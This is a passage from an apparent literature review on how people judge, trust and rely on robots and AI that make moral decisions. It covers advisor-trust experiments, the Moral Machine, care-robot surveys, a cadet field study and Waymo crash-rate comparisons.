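A person can also accept calculation in principle but complain that it has missed something. *When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) studied this complaint in decisions about employees, through four laboratory experiments with 798 people in total and a randomised experiment with 1,654 people in an organisation.

Participants thought it was less fair for an algorithm to evaluate employees than for a person to, even when the decisions were identical. They assumed the algorithm had used less accurate information, because they expected it to leave out qualities that are hard to quantify and to take the rest out of context. A manager might know that an employee's sales fell because she was training two new colleagues, whereas the algorithm might have data only on the fall.

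This complaint is easier to answer than the objection to taboo trade-offs. If a care robot scores a resident's refusal of medicine without accounting for the fact that the tablets make her sick, the designer can add side effects as an input, but more inputs would not satisfy someone who thinks it is wrong to score her refusal at all.

Newman and colleagues varied who made the decision and inferred from participants' beliefs that reducing people to numbers was what made it seem unfair. A manager who rates staff on a points system also reduces them to numbers. Testing whether people would find that manager just as unfair requires varying the method separately from the decision-maker, as Dietvorst and Bartels did.

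### Trust in advisors who weigh lives

Myers and Everett examined the related question of whether people trust an advisor less for reasoning about results. They preregistered all four studies, publishing their plans before collecting the data, and all the participants lived in Britain.

In the first two studies, each participant saw either human advisors or AI advisors. One dilemma was whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers would not find the people hiding with it. A utilitarian advisor recommended killing the baby because this would have better consequences overall. A non-utilitarian advisor said that killing is wrong even when it has good consequences. Participants then rated the advisor's trustworthiness from 1 to 7.

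The distrust of AI advisors appeared in both studies. In the second, the standardised effect was 0.29, which Myers and Everett treat as small to medium. The kind of advice had a larger effect, 0.42 in favour of the non-utilitarian advisor.

The data do not support the claim in the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* that distrust of AI is particularly strong when the advice is utilitarian. In the second study, utilitarian advice reduced trust in humans and AI by similar amounts. When the researchers adjusted for whether participants agreed with the advice, utilitarian advice about killing reduced trust in the human more than in the AI.

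Participants' trust depended more on whether they agreed with the advisor than on the advisor's moral theory. In the first study, 70% of participants favoured sacrificing one person when the death was a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas into a room with fewer people. In those cases, participants trusted utilitarian advisors more. When the analysis adjusted for agreement, a small preference for non-utilitarian advisors remained, but the effect of agreement was several times larger.

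The second study also included milder choices, such as whether to spend a week building houses for strangers or looking after a lonely mother. People again trusted the utilitarian advisor less, but only because fewer of them agreed with it. A care robot's decisions would be more like these than like whether to smother a baby, so a robot might lose little trust for being utilitarian if people agreed with what it decided.

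The last study provides the best evidence on calculation. An armed man tells James that explosives will kill five of his colleagues unless James kills another colleague, chosen at random. In one variation, James becomes Julie. In another, about 1,000 people will die instead of five. The 377 participants compared four advisors:

| Advisor | James, 5 lives | Julie, 5 lives | James, 1,000 lives |
|---|---|---|---|
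| Always utilitarian | Kill | Kill | Kill |
| Never utilitarian | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Responds to the number of lives | Refuse | Refuse | Kill |
| Responds to something irrelevant | Refuse | Kill | Refuse |

Participants most trusted the advisor who always refused, and least trusted the one influenced by James's sex. They agreed with the advisor who responded to the number of lives about as much as with the one who always refused, but they trusted the former less.

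A machine that gives any fixed weight to each life saved must eventually behave like the advisor that changed its answer. If killing one person counts as 100 and each life saved counts as 1, the machine will not kill one person to save five, but it will to save 1,000. The study therefore suggests that people may distrust a machine for doing what a calculation requires, even if they agree with its answers. However, participants may simply have valued an advisor that would never recommend killing. Also, the utilitarian advisors in the first two studies gave no scores and argued from results in ordinary words.

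When participants were asked which of the four advisors was most likely to be an AI, 48.5% chose the one that always recommended killing, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. In the second study, participants were also more surprised by non-utilitarian advice when it came from an AI. Designers who build a machine that follows duties may therefore have to overcome the public's assumption that it actually decides by counting lives.

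### Expecting, permitting, blaming and trusting

These results seem to conflict with an earlier finding that people want robots to be utilitarian. In *Sacrifice one for the good of many?*, Malle and colleagues (2015) asked people about a human or a robot who could sacrifice one person to save four from a runaway trolley. According to *Ethics 4.0* (Soares, Piçarra and colleagues, 2023), participants expected the robot, more than the human, to make the sacrifice. They blamed the human more for sacrificing someone than for doing nothing, and they blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing.

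Laakasuo (2023) gives a different account of the blame results in *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, writing that the robot received the same blame whatever it chose, and no more than the human. Malle and colleagues' own summary agrees with Soares and colleagues. In both accounts, people still judged the human's choice differently from the robot's.

Much of the apparent conflict with Myers and Everett comes from what participants were asked. People who "expect" a robot to do something may be predicting that it will or thinking that it ought to, and they can do either without relying on the robot.

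| What the study measures | What the participant judges | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting | What the agent will do | People predict that an AI will be utilitarian (Myers and Everett) |
| Permitting | Whether the agent may do it | As many people allowed a robot to divert a train as allowed a repairman (Chen and Xie) |
| Blaming | How much the agent is at fault afterwards | People blamed a robot more than a human for not making the sacrifice (Malle and colleagues) |
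| Trusting | Whether to rely on the agent | People trusted advisors less for recommending that someone kill an innocent person (Myers and Everett) |

The same person might predict that a robot will divert the train, think it permissible to do so, blame the robot if it doesn't, and still refuse to have it in her home, where she might be the one it sacrifices. Trust has to cover decisions the robot has not yet made, rather than a single past action, as blame does.

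The dilemmas also differ in how the death comes about. Diverting a trolley kills someone as a side effect. In similar cases in Myers and Everett's first study, people trusted utilitarian advisors more. They distrusted these advisors most when the plan used a person's death as the means of saving others.

Other findings suggest that people don't always want robots to save the most lives. Laakasuo describes an experiment about a rescue at sea in which two drunk people have caused an accident that also endangers an innocent person. Participants condemned a robot for saving the drunk people instead of the innocent person, but accepted either choice from a human lifeguard. People may allow robots less discretion than humans, and the choice they require of a robot may depend on the situation.

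The robot's looks may also matter. In Laakasuo's first study, 624 people saw a photograph of either a human or one of four robots, then read a series of dilemmas in which this agent had either sacrificed someone or refused to. They rated the morality of each decision from 1 to 7. Sacrifices by the two creepiest robots scored 0.36 points lower than the same sacrifices by the human. When the agent refused to sacrifice anyone, the pattern reversed, and the creepy robots were rated relatively well.

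The evidence for this is weak. The combined effect of appearance and decision only just reached statistical significance, and the decision mattered far more than who made it. A second study, with 221 visitors to a Finnish library, used computer-generated faces and found no effect. Laakasuo thinks photographs may be necessary to make a robot creepy enough, and calls for independent replication. Even so, a manufacturer that tested acceptance with a friendly-looking robot could not assume that people would approve of the same decision-making system in a robot that looked different.

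People may find a care robot's behaviour more acceptable but trust the robot less for it. Soares and colleagues asked 524 people, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, about a nurse or a robot whose patient refuses medicine. Participants found it more acceptable to respect the refusal than to put the patient's health first, but they rated the agent who respected it as warmer, less competent and less trustworthy. An agent can therefore gain trust by overriding a competent patient's wishes, and a care home that set its robot's weights to maximise acceptance scores would choose the behaviour that people trusted less.

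### Explanations in scores and in reasons

Narayanan hopes machines will earn acceptance by giving reasons for their decisions. A numerical reasoner could report its scores or translate them into ordinary language.

Explanations in words can be persuasive. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated a language model's moral advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than that of a newspaper's ethics columnist. Like *A moral Turing test*, this study measured how people judge written reasoning, not whether they would let a robot act on it.

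The best style of explanation may depend on what is at stake. PsyPost reports an experiment on chatbots that gave moral advice in either a warm or a competent style. When little was at stake, people tended to trust the warm chatbot more. In serious cases, they attributed more moral capacity to the competent one, especially when it recommended a utilitarian trade-off. One of the researchers suggests that people want careful reasoning and clear explanations for hard choices. A care robot might therefore need to give a gentle reminder about a missed vitamin, but a fuller explanation before it overrides a refusal of heart medicine.

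Earlier studies give less reason for optimism about robots. In *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors*, Banks and Koban (2021) first asked 348 Americans to explain why a robot or a human had behaved well or badly in short videos. From the answers, they identified the kinds of ground rules people thought lay behind the behaviour. They then had a robot use such rules to explain its own morally ambiguous behaviour, on video and face to face. The explanations had only limited effects on how people judged the robot's responsibility, and there was some evidence that people who feared new technology rejected them.

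None of these studies compared an explanation in scores with one in reasons. With scores, an engineer or a court can see exactly what to dispute. But a resident who hears that her autonomy scored 1 and her health scored 2 learns that the robot gave her wishes a number, which may offend her more than the decision did. An explanation in ordinary words could leave out the numbers, but if it also hid the fact that the robot used them, her acceptance would rest on a false idea of how the robot decides.

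### The missing comparison

None of the experiments in this section compares a numerical ethical reasoner with a non-numerical one that reaches the same verdicts. Dietvorst and Bartels come closest, but their participants learned how the insurer would decide but not what it decided, so they could have expected maximisation to produce worse decisions.

A care robot would make the comparison fairly easy. The experimenter could describe ten cases in which a resident refuses medicine, and two robots that respond identically in all of them. One robot scores each option for health and autonomy, weights the scores and chooses the option with the highest total. The other applies ranked rules, such as preventing serious harm first and respecting refusals second. Each participant would see only one robot's method and ten decisions.

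The two descriptions would have to be equally long and easy to follow. Both robots would use the same facts about the resident, so that participants could not object that only one had left something out. Some verdicts should favour the resident's wishes and others her health, so that participants do not assume the scoring robot is utilitarian. The cost of a nurse's time should appear in only some cases, to show whether people object to all scoring or only to taboo trade-offs.

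Two more groups would read about a human nurse, who uses a scoring sheet in one version and the ranked rules in the other. If people disliked the scoring robot and the scoring nurse equally, their objection would be to calculation itself. If they disliked only the scoring robot, their objection would be to a machine using that method.

Researchers should ask participants separately what they expect the robot to do in a new case, whether it should be allowed to make such decisions, how much they would blame it for a bad result, and whether they would rely on it for a relative. A further test could use the same scoring robot for everyone and vary only the explanation, giving some participants the scores and others an accurate account in words.

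The study would have to be large. In Dietvorst and Bartels' last study, mentioning maximisation had an effect of about 0.15 standard deviations for the algorithm. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small between two robots, an experimenter needs about 700 people in each group. Detecting an equally small difference between the effect for robots and the effect for nurses takes about 1,400 people in each of four groups, or 5,600 in all.

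## Surveys and studies of people with real robots

In most experiments on moral machines, people judge decisions that affect strangers. Researchers can also use surveys to ask people which car they would buy for their own family, and field studies to record what people do when a robot gives them advice. The two methods sometimes produce different results about how readily people accept machines in moral roles.

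### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

A self-driving car that always minimised deaths would sometimes kill its own passenger. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, asked Americans about such cars in six online surveys of 182 to 451 participants each.

In the first survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it saved one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved. In the third, participants imagined themselves in the car with another person, sometimes a family member. Even with a family member in the car, their average rating of the sacrifice stayed on the moral side of the scale.

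Respondents did not want to own a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more pedestrians, though. Their median likelihood of buying one was 19 on a scale from 1 to 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect its passengers even if that meant killing 10 or 20 pedestrians. In the fourth survey, people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but 33 as a program for a car they might buy themselves.

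Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because fewer people would die if every car minimised deaths, but each buyer has a reason to choose a car that protects her first. Governments often resolve such conflicts by law, for instance by requiring children to be vaccinated before they start school. But in the last two surveys, most participants did not want the law to require cars to sacrifice their passengers. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

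A law requiring self-driving cars to minimise deaths could increase deaths by putting buyers off. Suppose the cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year without the law and 1,010 with it. If the law delayed their adoption by one year, it would take a century to make up for the 1,000 deaths not prevented in that year.

Nobody could buy a fully self-driving car in 2015, so these answers are only a rough guide to what people would buy. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) warns against drawing early conclusions from such surveys for this reason. It was also certain in the survey stories who would die, whereas a real car could only estimate probabilities. And someone choosing between a robotaxi and the bus probably doesn't know how the car's software would weigh her safety in a crash.

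Still, survey participants were willing to let a car count lives, and their approval rose with the number of lives it would save. They also rated self-sacrifice as about equally moral whether a human driver or an algorithm chose it. Most of their resistance appeared when their own lives were among those counted.

### Forty million choices

The same three researchers helped create the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars whose brakes have failed. Each session has 13 accidents, and in each one the user clicks on one of two outcomes, one in which the car stays on course and one in which it swerves. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports nearly 40 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

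The game varied nine features: whether the potential victims were humans or pets, how many there were, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. The researchers estimated how much each feature changed a character's chance of being spared, averaged over the other features.

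Users' strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The chance of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones, so users choosing between the two spared the young about three times in four. Preferences for women over men and for executives over homeless people were weaker but still clear.

The 0.49 measures how often users chose the young and is a poor guide to how much more they valued them, so it should not be put into a car as the extra weight of a young life. The difference would be 1 if every user thought a child's life worth very slightly more than a pensioner's, because they would all spare the child. It would be only 0.5 if half of them thought the child's life worth a hundred times more and the other half tossed a coin.

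Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries by their preferences. A Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe, an Eastern one included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and a Southern one included many Latin American countries. According to MIT News, people in the Southern countries had a stronger tendency to spare the young, especially compared with those in the Eastern countries. A manufacturer that used local opinion to set how much weight its cars give to different lives would therefore need different settings in Mexico and Japan, and might have to change them when a car crossed a border.

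The huge sample makes random error tiny, but it does not make the users representative, because they had found the website and wanted to play. Old people who never go online, for example, were not counted on whether the car should spare the young. The number of respondents ranged from 101 in one country to 448,125 in another. Among the 492,921 people who gave personal details, differences in age, sex, education, income, politics and religion changed the strength of the preferences but did not reverse any of them. This is reassuring about differences among users, but it can't show what non-users think.

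Awad and colleagues do not claim that governments must follow these preferences. They note that sparing the young conflicts with Germany's ban on distinguishing between people by age, but they expect a strong public backlash the first time a car following such a ban sacrifices children.

### When people can ask for equal treatment

Users of the Moral Machine had to choose a victim and could not ask the car to ignore age or status. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argue that this format created the apparent preference for treating people unequally. When they offered participants the option of equal treatment, most chose it.

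The Moral Machine team replied that the wording had made equality look too attractive. A car that treats children and elderly people equally sounds fair, but as Cosmos' *How morally egalitarian are we?* explains, one could also describe it as killing both indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had themselves tried a wording between these extremes in a second study, and the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions.

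The team also released data from another part of the website, where users who had made 13 decisions could move a slider for each of the nine features to show how much it mattered to them. Cosmos reports that these answers again favoured unequal treatment. But the sliders are not an independent check, because each one started at the position implied by the user's earlier choices. Anyone who wanted equality had to move the slider away from a preference that the forced choices might have created.

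Both sets of answers could be sincere. A person may believe that nobody should program cars to rank people by age, and also that a car that must hit either a child or a pensioner should spare the child, since the first belief is about a rule for millions of cars and the second is about a single accident. If designers set a car's weights using answers about single accidents, the people who gave those answers could still vote to ban the car.

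### Which robots people find acceptable

Many people may have to decide whether a robot should look after a parent, while hardly anyone will have to choose between two victims. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered survey of 589 Americans about 100 ways of using or treating AI. The sample matched the US population in sex, age and political affiliation.

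Each participant saw 12 of the 100 items. For each item, they ticked whichever of five descriptions applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. They then rated how acceptable they found the use, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 as neutral. The table shows six items, with the average rating and the share of participants who ticked each of four descriptions.

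| Use | Acceptability | Risky | Beneficial | Unnatural | Reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robot gives classroom lectures instead of a teacher | 3.72 | 37% | 53% | 58% | 48% |
| AI drives a car with no human on board | 3.43 | 94% | 35% | 28% | 38% |
| A robot cares for an elderly parent, including company and hygiene | 2.82 | 68% | 43% | 55% | 43% |
| A robot operates with no doctor present | 1.90 | 96% | 28% | 63% | 49% |
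| A robot cares for children, including feeding and nappies | 1.89 | 86% | 15% | 78% | 47% |
| AI decides whether to launch conventional bombs or missiles | 1.34 | 97% | 11% | 64% | 64% |

People thought the driverless car was riskier and less beneficial than the elder-care robot, but found it more acceptable. This may be partly because they were about half as likely to call it unnatural.

Eriksson and colleagues used the five descriptions to predict 91.4% of the variation in acceptability among the 100 items. They predicted each item's rating from a formula fitted to the other 99, so the item's own rating could not influence the prediction. But the same people had ticked the descriptions and rated the items, and someone who dislikes a use may tick "risky" to be consistent. When the researchers gave equal weight to the descriptions ticked by people who accepted a use and by people who rejected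 it, the figure fell to 46.6%.

A separate formula for personal uses gives a rough estimate of how much a good safety record might raise ratings. If nobody thought the driverless car risky any more, its predicted rating would rise by about 1 point, to 4.4, just on the acceptable side of neutral. The elder-care robot would gain only 0.7 points and reach 3.5, so most of its low rating has other causes. The formula describes differences between uses, so these figures are only illustrations and don't show that new evidence would change anyone's mind.

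The formula also fits the elder-care robot rather badly, predicting a score of 3.28 when the actual score was 2.82. People may have an objection to the robot that none of the five descriptions covers, or the gap could be chance, since only about 70 people rated each item. The wording may also have lowered the score. Participants read about "relying on" a robot to care for a parent, which suggests that the family has handed over the job, and they might have given a higher rating to a robot that helped a human carer.

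The results for cars are also hard to compare with other polls because the questions were worded differently. Pew's 2026 survey asked how comfortable people would feel riding in a driverless car, while Eriksson and colleagues asked whether it was acceptable to let AI drive a car. Someone who would never ride in a driverless car might still find it acceptable for others to do so.

People with more experience of AI found its uses somewhat more acceptable (a correlation of 0.22), though they may have sought that experience because they already approved. None of the five descriptions mentions how the AI reaches its decisions, so we can't tell from the survey whether people would prefer a care robot that follows ranked rules to one that assigns a score to their parent's autonomy.

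### How thin the evidence on care robots can be

European figures on care robots are older or come from small groups. *Views on Using Social Robots in Professional Caregiving* (Busse, Kernebeck and colleagues, 2021) cites a Eurobarometer survey, one of the European Union's regular opinion polls, in which 27% of 26,751 people said robots should not be used in health care. The question covered everything from surgical robots to robot companions, so it is unclear what the 27% objected to.

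Busse and colleagues held a workshop in Zurich in February 2020. The 88 participants, from Austria, Germany and Switzerland, included health workers, students, patient advocates, software developers and government officials. They discussed four possible futures for professional care, ranging from no technology to robots working without humans. Most favoured care by people supported by technology and thought care by robots alone unlikely.

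The workshop is weak evidence of what patients would accept. The participants were mostly professionals with an interest in the subject, and they heard expert talks about robots between discussions. The researchers analysed notes of these table discussions, in which nobody had to decide whether to let a robot wash them. The workshop is more useful as a source of questions for larger studies. For example, some participants feared a two-tier health service, which a survey about a robot's manners or safety would not cover.

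### Robot advice in a military exercise

Field studies can place people alongside a real robot for longer. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 American military cadets, with an average age of 19, who worked with an assistant for three months as part of a course. Of these, 41 were randomly assigned a robot with a humanlike head and face, and 21 a human. Both kinds of assistant helped with tasks such as gathering intelligence and checking targets in a realistic simulation of a command centre.

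At the end, the cadets faced a moral dilemma about an imaginary war, with five options.

| Option | Who dies | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the soldiers and no civilians | 6 million |
| 2 | Most of the soldiers and a few civilians | 6 million |
| 3 | A balance of soldiers and civilians | 5 million |
| 4 | Most of the civilians and a few soldiers | 5 million |
| 5 | All the civilians and no soldiers | 4 million |

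Each cadet chose three times: first without advice, then after the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which favours option 5, and finally after it recommended minimising civilian deaths, which favours option 1. Before any advice, 61% chose one of the three compromises.

After the first recommendation, just under half of the cadets in each group changed their answer (20 of the 41 with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human). The typical answer moved from option 2 to option 3. After the second recommendation, 28 of these 30 cadets changed again. Everyone who changed their answer at that stage chose an option with fewer civilian deaths, and about a third of all the cadets gave a final answer that protected civilians more than their first.

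The cadets' explanations sound much less favourable to the robot than their choices. One wrote, "He is a computer program and does not know moral correctness." Another did not trust "the morals of a computer", and a third found the robot useful for intelligence but not for advice. Cadets with a human assistant could be just as rude, and one called his an idiot, but none of them doubted that the assistant could reason morally. The robot seems to have had about as much influence as the human but less moral authority.

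In Tossell and colleagues' study of influence on moral judgements, the robot and human groups differed by about 1 percentage point. Because the groups were small, the margin of error is about 26 points either way, so the robot could have been considerably more or less persuasive than the human. The evidence is therefore much less precise than the researchers' conclusion that robots can influence moral judgements as effectively as humans. They describe a statistical test of whether the two effects were equivalent but do not report its result.

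The study also lacked a control group that received no advice. Some cadets might have changed their minds simply because they were asked the same question again. Others may have found the argument for saving two million lives convincing and paid little attention to who made it. In their explanations, very few cadets said they were just following the assistant.

Tossell and colleagues' counts offer little support for their suggestion that robot advice encouraged cadets to think in numbers, while human advice made them think about the advisor. After the first recommendation, 49% of cadets advised by a robot and 43% of those advised by a human gave reasons about outcomes, such as the total number of deaths. After the second, 22% of the robot group and 38% of the human group did.

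The exercise was realistic, but the dilemma was a written story, and the cadets received the recommendations as text even when they came from the robot. Three months of working together may have made the robot more persuasive, but the study cannot confirm this because it had no comparison group that had only just met the robot. The study adds to the earlier experiments a case in which people denied a machine's moral competence but still revised their moral judgements after its advice.

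### Following a robot that has failed

The staged evacuation described earlier tested reliance more directly, because the volunteers had to decide whether to follow the robot. All 26 followed it, including those who had just seen it fail.

Even in a small study, a result this extreme would be very unlikely if people like these volunteers followed such a robot less than about 87% of the time. But the experiment did not include a human guide who had made the same mistakes. People might follow anyone who appears to be in charge when an alarm goes off, so the result may reflect how people behave in emergencies more than how they respond to robots.

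Wagner's 2024 talk drew on the same group's work, so it is not an independent replication. The cadet study is not one either, because its robot had not visibly failed and nobody's safety seemed to depend on it. It is still unknown how often people would follow a faulty robot in a hospital or a care home, where they have time to think and a nurse to ask.

### Why answers and actions come apart

Survey questions usually don't include an alternative, so people can reject a care robot without saying who will help their mother out of bed instead. The Zurich participants thought care without technology was unrealistic because there are too few carers. A family that cannot find a carer may accept a robot it would have rejected in a survey. In the evacuation, people had to either follow the robot or find a way out through the smoke alone.

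People also compare a machine with the humans available to them. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) asked 55 Colombian students whether they would turn to an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a friend, an adult or a priest in each of 30 situations. The students preferred humans for social and moral questions, but those who trusted people less were more likely to choose the AI. The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, but the result hints that a robot could gain users because people have lost confidence in a hospital or care home.

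The setting also matters. The evacuation robot was labelled as an emergency guide, and the cadets' robot had an official role in their course, so both had the authority of the institution that put them there. A survey question about "an AI robot" has no such endorsement, and many people will think of films or news stories instead.

A robot's advice can influence people who don't trust the robot. A cadet who thinks that a computer has no morals can still notice that one option kills two million fewer people after the robot points it out. Asking him whether he trusts the robot would not reveal this influence. Requiring a human to make the final decision would not remove it, because the human in this study always did.

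The opposite can also happen, as when Bonnefon and colleagues' participants praised a car they did not intend to buy. Survey approval, whether high or low, therefore does not establish whether people will use a robot.

### Reliance and reliability

How often people rely on a robot does not show whether their trust is warranted. Suppose a care robot gives 100 pieces of advice, 90 of them right. One nurse follows all 100. A second follows 90 chosen at random, so on average she follows 9 of the 10 bad ones and ignores 9 good ones. A third follows the 90 good ones and ignores the 10 bad ones. The second and third nurses rely on the robot equally often, but only the third can tell when its advice is right. If all three said in a survey that they trusted the robot, their answers would not show this difference.

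To judge whether trust in a robot is warranted, a researcher has to vary how well the robot performs and see whether people's behavior changes. In the evacuation study, volunteers followed the faulty robot as readily as the competent one. This is better evidence of misplaced trust than the overall share of volunteers who followed the robot, because following it would have been sensible if it had always led people the right way.

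Moral advice is harder to grade as right or wrong. The cadets' assistants recommended opposite extremes, which could not both have been best, and most of the cadets who changed their minds after the first recommendation changed them again after the second. Without an agreed answer, nobody can say which change was the mistake. Several cadets cited a rule they considered settled, that civilians should not die in place of soldiers. By that rule the first recommendation was wrong, and nearly half of the cadets changed their answers after receiving it, whether it came from a robot or a human.

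## What the record of deployed robots can prove

To know whether people are right to rely on a robot, someone has to count how often it fails. Robotaxis provide the largest such count for any cognitive robot. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars drove 271 million driverless miles, passing pedestrians and cyclists who had never agreed to take part in a trial.

### The crash rates in Narayanan's review

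In his 2023 review, Narayanan quotes an estimate from the website of Jerry, a car insurance company, that self-driving cars in the United States had 9.1 accidents per million miles, compared with 4.1 for cars with human drivers. He infers that automated cars may crash more often than average even if they kill fewer people.

The two numbers count different things. At the time, companies had to tell the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) about almost any physical contact involving an automated car, while human drivers report only about half of their crashes.

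Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, examined the companies' reports for 2021 to 2024. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. They removed duplicates, crashes on private land and crashes with a human at the wheel, which left 736 crashes. The automated car was standing still in 429 of these. For each crash they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes (22%).

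If the same share applied to Narayanan's 9.1, the rate would be about 2.0, half the human figure. The estimate he quotes covers different crashes, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that the reporting threshold alone can reverse the comparison.

His review also mixes driverless cars with driver-assisted ones. It mentions 11 deaths in four months of 2022, ten of them involving Teslas, but these cars had driver assistance, which requires a human to keep watch. Such deaths may reflect poor supervision as much as poor software, so they are weak evidence about driverless cars.

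Crude crash rates can also make the cars look safer than they are. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Waymo reported about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 and fewer than six in 2026. But NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the most trivial contacts in June 2025, so part of the fall comes from the change in reporting rules.

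### Waymo against human drivers

Better comparisons count only the kinds of crash that would be reported for both human drivers and driverless cars. Teoh and colleagues found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers in the same cities and years. Waymo has also published its own results. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study in which Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets where available.

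| Who did the analysis | Waymo miles | Outcome | Reduction against human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271 million | Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% |
| Waymo | 271 million | Crashes with any injury | 82% |
| IIHS | 50 million | Crashes a person would report to police | 68% (60% to 75%) |
| IIHS | 50 million | Crashes with any injury | 81% (68% to 89%) |
| Swiss Re with Waymo | 25 million | Injury claims | 92% |
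| Swiss Re with Waymo | 25 million | Property damage claims | 88% |

The IIHS paper is a preprint and has not yet passed peer review. The peer-reviewed study by Waymo's staff found its largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* indirectly supports this finding, because the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers.

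It is reassuring that the methods agree, but all the studies that calculate rates use mileage from Waymo itself. Other companies do not publish enough mileage for anyone to calculate their rates, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The results are therefore evidence about one company's cars in a few mostly warm cities.

The most striking percentages come from very few crashes. By the end of 2025, Waymo's cars had been in three crashes with serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 38. That is a 92% reduction, but a count of three is consistent with a true reduction anywhere from about 77% to 98%.

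Some of the institute's headline results are weaker still. Waymo's cars seemed 40% less likely than human-driven cars to be rear-ended, but the interval runs from 65% less likely to 3% more likely. Their rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but that estimate is based on three crashes, and its interval runs from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. Waymo's larger dataset gives stronger evidence on cyclist crashes that cause injuries. Its cars had seven by the end of 2025, against 46 expected.

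### Which humans, on which streets

The number of "expected" crashes depends on the benchmark. The next table shows how many human-driven vehicles are in a crash that injures someone, per million miles driven. The middle column adds the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police, a correction Waymo also makes.

| City | Police reports only (IIHS) | With unreported crashes added | Waymo's benchmark |
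|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.50 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.34 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 7.47 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction explains nearly all of the difference. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still four times the figure in the middle column. IIHS used the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and crowded districts have more crashes. Waymo's own rate in the city was 0.77, which is 90% below its benchmark but only 59% below the middle-column figure.

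Waymo's adjustment is reasonable, because a taxi in a busy centre should not be compared with drivers in quiet suburbs. But a reader who sees only "90%" cannot tell how much of it depends on the adjustment. The institute's result for all reportable crashes in San Francisco, a 35% reduction, is by contrast probably too low. More than half of the recorded human crashes there involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, which suggests San Francisco's records miss many minor human crashes.

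The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA (2026) calls this average far too low a bar. Waymo uses a tougher standard in its simulations, a sober driver who is watching the danger, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Swiss Re compared Waymo with people driving the newest cars, which have better safety features, and the reductions barely changed, at 90% for injury claims and 86% for property damage claims.

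The average driver is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, if robotaxis mainly replace average drivers. A careful parent deciding whether to drive her child or call a robotaxi needs a comparison with a sober, attentive driver.

Robotaxi crashes are less likely to injure someone partly because many of the cars are empty. In 31 of the institute's 64 crashes, nobody was in the Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* found that, among crashes above a fixed level of severity, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% for human-driven cars. For robotaxis with people inside, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about two-fifths of the gap. Exposing fewer people to crashes is a benefit, but it isn't evidence of better driving. Teoh and colleagues point out that robotaxis could cancel that benefit by adding traffic.

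### How many miles prove a low death rate

Deaths are so rare that a fleet can drive a long way without one by luck. If cars kill at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of no deaths in *n* miles is

e^(−rn)

To show with 95% confidence that its true death rate is below *r* per mile, a fleet must drive about 3/*r* miles without a death. If the rate were *r*, the chance of driving that far without a death would be about 5%.

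In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this formula to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

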